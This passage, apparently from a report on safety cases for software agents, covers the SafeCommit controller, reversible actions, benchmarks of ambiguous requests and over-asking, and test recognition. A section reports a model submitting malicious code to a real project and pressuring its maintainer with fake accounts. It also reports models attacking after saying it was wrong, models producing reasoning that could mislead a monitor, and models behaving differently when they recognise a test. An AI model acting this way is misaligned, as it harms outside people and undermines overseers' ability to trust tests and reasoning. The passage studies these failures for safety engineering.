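3. It scores the others by how badly they fit the evidence and drops those above a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using past cases in which they know the true state.
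4. It merges states that permit exactly the same actions, since the differences between them can't affect the decision.
5. It releases an action only if the action is safe in every state that remains.
6. If no action passes, it runs a check with few side effects, chosen to eliminate the states that stand in the way, and then repeats the process.
7. If no check is worth running, or the budget for checks runs out, it waits for new information, passes the decision to a person or gives up.

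Step 5 is a worst-case rule like those discussed earlier, applied to a set of states that calibration has narrowed down.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent's notes from last month describe one folder as disposable. The weights below are invented.

| Possible state | Weight | Delete the folder | Move it to a holding area for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files, with copies in the backup | 80% | Safe | Safe |
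| The only copy of a report | 15% | Unsafe | Safe |
| A link to a backed-up folder that colleagues are using | 5% | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The controller can't release either action yet. It can compare the files with the backup or check whether the folder is a link. SafeCommit scores each check by dividing the expected reduction in the weight of the blocking states by the check's cost. The states that block deletion start with 20 percent of the weight. If backup copies exist, which has an 85 percent chance, comparing the files with the backup will reduce that weight to 5 percent. If they don't, it will reduce it to 15 percent. The expected weight after the comparison is 6.5 percent, a reduction of 13.5 points. The same calculation for the link check gives a reduction of 5.5 points. The controller therefore runs the backup comparison first, unless it costs more than about two and a half times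 as much as the link check.

If the comparison finds no copies, only the second state remains possible, so the agent may move the folder but not delete it. If it finds copies, the agent still has to check for a link. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not answer either question, because the user may not know.

The guarantee is simple to prove. Let *α* be the highest acceptable probability that the threshold removes the true state. If the true state is still in the set, any action that the controller releases is safe in it, so an unsafe release can happen only when the true state is missing. If the original list omits the true state with probability *β*, then

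P(unsafe action) ≤ *β* + (1 − *β*) × *α*.

Calibration controls *α* but does nothing about *β*, and a novel situation is often one that the list omits.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with 4,000 test episodes in each of ten repetitions. Each episode had three to six possible states and three possible actions, and *α* was 5 percent.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken |
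|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check one state at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Decline when the evidence conflicts | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from checking at all. One random check cut unsafe actions from 41.2 to 4.8 percent, and SafeCommit's more careful procedure roughly halved the remainder. The simulated conditions were also favorable. The simulation did not include a language model, every check gave a correct answer, and the list of possible states always included the true one. When the researchers omitted the true state from the list in about 10 percent of episodes, unsafe actions rose from 2.6 to 10.1 percent.

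The certificate rests on three other assumptions that a safety case would have to support. The cases in use must resemble the calibration cases. The rules that label an action safe or unsafe in each state must be right, and Akewar and Ranjan want engineers to write them independently of the model that proposes the actions. The guarantee also covers one decision at a time, so the risk adds up over a long task. In addition, the world can change after the check. For example, a colleague may save a new file in the folder a second before the agent deletes it.

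### Making actions reversible

Moving the folder to a holding area protects the new file as well. Making actions reversible is probably the most useful design rule for software agents, because it works even when nobody foresaw why an action might be wrong, as long as someone notices the mistake in time to undo it.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a folder holds the only copy of work that would take 100 hours to redo. Deleting it has an expected cost of 2 hours. If the agent moves it instead, and the owner has a 90 percent chance of noticing within 30 days and needs half an hour to restore it, the expected cost is

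0.02 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2 hours.

To achieve the same by better checking alone, engineers would have to cut the chance of a wrong deletion tenfold.

Engineers can make many other actions reversible. An agent can save an email as a draft, prepare a list of changes before applying them, or work on a copy of a database. SafeCommit uses such previews as checks and lets the agent try reversible changes before committing to them. It requires certification before any irreversible action, such as sending a message or exposing a secret.

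A step that is reversible by itself may not stay reversible. If one agent moves files to a holding area and another empties the area to save space, together they have deleted the files. A step can also be undone too late, for example after a program has used a wrong figure to pay people. The safety case therefore needs to state how long each action stays reversible, who would notice a mistake, and what else might depend on the result by the time they noticed.

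### Ambiguous requests

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when a harmless request has a dangerous interpretation. Most of the benchmark concerns attacks, but 55 tasks have no attacker. In these tasks, the user makes an ordinary request that is vague, urgent or hard to undo. The obvious shortcut would do damage, for example because the target is unclear or the records are out of date. A safe agent first investigates without changing anything, then narrows the task, asks a question or declines the destructive option.

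The agents used working tools in isolated containers, so the evaluation could consider what had changed as well as what the agents reported. Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe outcomes, at 20 percent of tasks, and GLM-4.7-Flash had the highest, at 61.8 percent. GPT-5.4's rate was 30.9 percent. Newer models may well do better.

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the results, including its own, so its lead warrants some caution. With 55 tasks, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 33 percent. More importantly, the researchers scored these tasks only for safety, so an agent that refused all 55 would have had a perfect score.

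Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both kinds of error. They argue that training, benchmarks and product statistics all reward agents for carrying on, since an agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right scores better than one that stops to ask. They want agents to abstain with a stated reason. The agent should hold back the next action, name what is missing and take a specific step to get it. They distinguish three gaps:

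| What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A detail that the action requires | "Give Sarah a bonus", with no amount and several Sarahs | Ask for exactly that detail |
| Confirmation of a fact | A web page doesn't show whether an order went through | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person |
| Permission for this particular step | The agent is about to change someone's pay | State the exact change and ask for approval |

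The researchers built 120 hazardous scenarios in personnel work and computer operations, each with something missing, and 24 safe ones in which the user had supplied what was missing. They tested seven models under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no policy on when to stop. In the second, it had instructions on when to stop. In the third, a separate program intercepted each tool call, checked that the required details were present and that the relevant facts held, and used a second model to check whether the user had approved the action. The second model was given the conversation but not the agent's reasoning.

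For four of the models, the table gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, then the share of safe scenarios it completed.

| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

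With instructions alone, GPT-4o completed only one safe task in 24, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. The separate program did better on both measures for every model except Llama, which completed fewer safe tasks with it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think the ceiling of about 90 percent comes from scenarios in which the agent declined without calling a tool, so the program had nothing to intercept. If so, the figures understate how many dangerous actions it prevented.

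The evidence is still limited because, with only 24 safe scenarios, a score of 92 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 73 to 99 percent. The researchers also used a language model to expand 24 human-written scenarios into the full set of 144, so many of the 144 are variants of one another.

### The cost of unnecessary questions

An agent in normal use gets far more safe requests than hazardous ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests lack something the agent needs, and GPT-4o behaves as it did in the experiment.

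| Condition | Hazardous requests not stopped | Safe requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 9 | 204 |
| Instructions only | 3 | 939 |
| Separate program | 2 | 82 |

Even with the separate program, more than four in five pauses are unnecessary. If each unnecessary pause takes two minutes of somebody's time, that adds up to nearly three hours per 1,000 requests. That is not much time if the 18 necessary pauses prevented lost data or wrong payments, but it is a lot if they prevented misnamed files.

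People who answer many pointless questions also tend to stop reading them. If the user approved half of the 18 hazardous requests out of habit, 11 dangerous actions would go ahead instead of 2. Too many questions can also overload the people answering them, as happened during San Francisco's power cut. The safety case should therefore include the number of questions as well as the number of dangerous actions.

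Engineers can reduce the number of questions an agent asks, without accepting more risk, by having it ask only before steps that are hard to undo. An agent that moves a folder to a holding area hardly needs to ask first and can report the move in a short daily summary. Questions also work better when they name the file, the recipient or the amount, because the user has something specific to check.

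### An attack on a real project during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, its normal practice at the time, and had some safety filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with several models, including 10 in which an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of that model's 43 runs.

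In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that mistaken view explained the attack. During long tasks, the system periodically replaces the full record with a summary so that the model can keep track. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately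 asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's operator, and might carry more weight if it did.

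Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

In a safety case, an agent's answers about what is acceptable are weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. Its stated reasons can also mislead. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They warn that a monitor reading this reasoning may accept it.

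In SafeCommit's terms, the model had no evidence to exclude the state in which the maintainer was a real person, but dropped it anyway. A separate controller could have kept that state and blocked the attack, but only if someone had thought to list it. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the attack even if nobody had thought of that state.

### Agents that recognise tests

Unlike a car on a test track, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, and its behaviour may depend on them. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the AISI replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often raised the possibility that its alignment was being evaluated, meaning whether it acts as intended and keeps to its limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic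 disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the agent can recognise tests and behaves better in them. Suppose an agent completes 300 tests without a harmful action. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its rate of harmful actions is 1 percent. But if it recognised 90 percent of the tests and always behaved well in those, only about 30 tests are evidence of how it acts in real use, and the limit is 10 percent. Nobody knows precisely what share of tests an agent recognises. Researchers estimate it mainly from what the model writes in its reasoning, and a model might respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

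Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In September 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A model that attacks a target it correctly identifies as simulated might leave a real one alone. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real.

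Test results may also not carry over from one product to another. Li and colleagues ran eight models in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score on four kinds of attack ranged from 43.8 to 59.0 out of 100, depending on the framework. A company that buys a well-tested model and puts it in its own framework therefore has to repeat at least some of the tests.

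Testers can make an agent less likely to recognise a test by building tests from records of real work. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored use and treat a difference as a warning. Neither method proves that the agent can't tell tests from real use, so a safety case shouldn't depend on tests alone to rule out the most serious harms.

### What carries over from physical agents

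Limits on authority also work well for software agents and are often easier to enforce than in a car. An agent without the password for a backup can't delete it, whatever its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise insist that test environments should prevent harm even if a model attempts it. But these limits can also block legitimate tasks, since an agent that can't send email can't finish a task that requires it.

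Pausing is usually a better fallback for a software agent than stopping is for a car, but not always. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may leave both systems unusable. Engineers can avoid this by grouping the steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, which databases have long supported. This may not be possible when the steps involve several companies' services.

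Staged release also applies to software agents, and engineers can stage the agent's powers as well as the number of users. A new agent might begin by only reading files, then propose changes for a person to approve, then make reversible changes on its own. If people examine 300 proposed deletions and find none harmful, the harmful share is probably below 1 percent. At 1,000 deletions a day, that could still mean nearly ten harmful ones, so the holding area should stay. A small first stage matters even more for software agents than for cars, because thousands of copies of the same agent could misread the same kind of request within minutes.

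The proof of a safe following distance relies on equations for speed and braking, and software agents have no equivalent. No short list of measurable quantities determines whether an email will do harm, which may depend on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. Engineers can still prove things about the program around the model, for instance that it never releases a payment above a set amount without approval. That proof holds for requests nobody anticipated, but it doesn't show that payments below the limit go to the right people.
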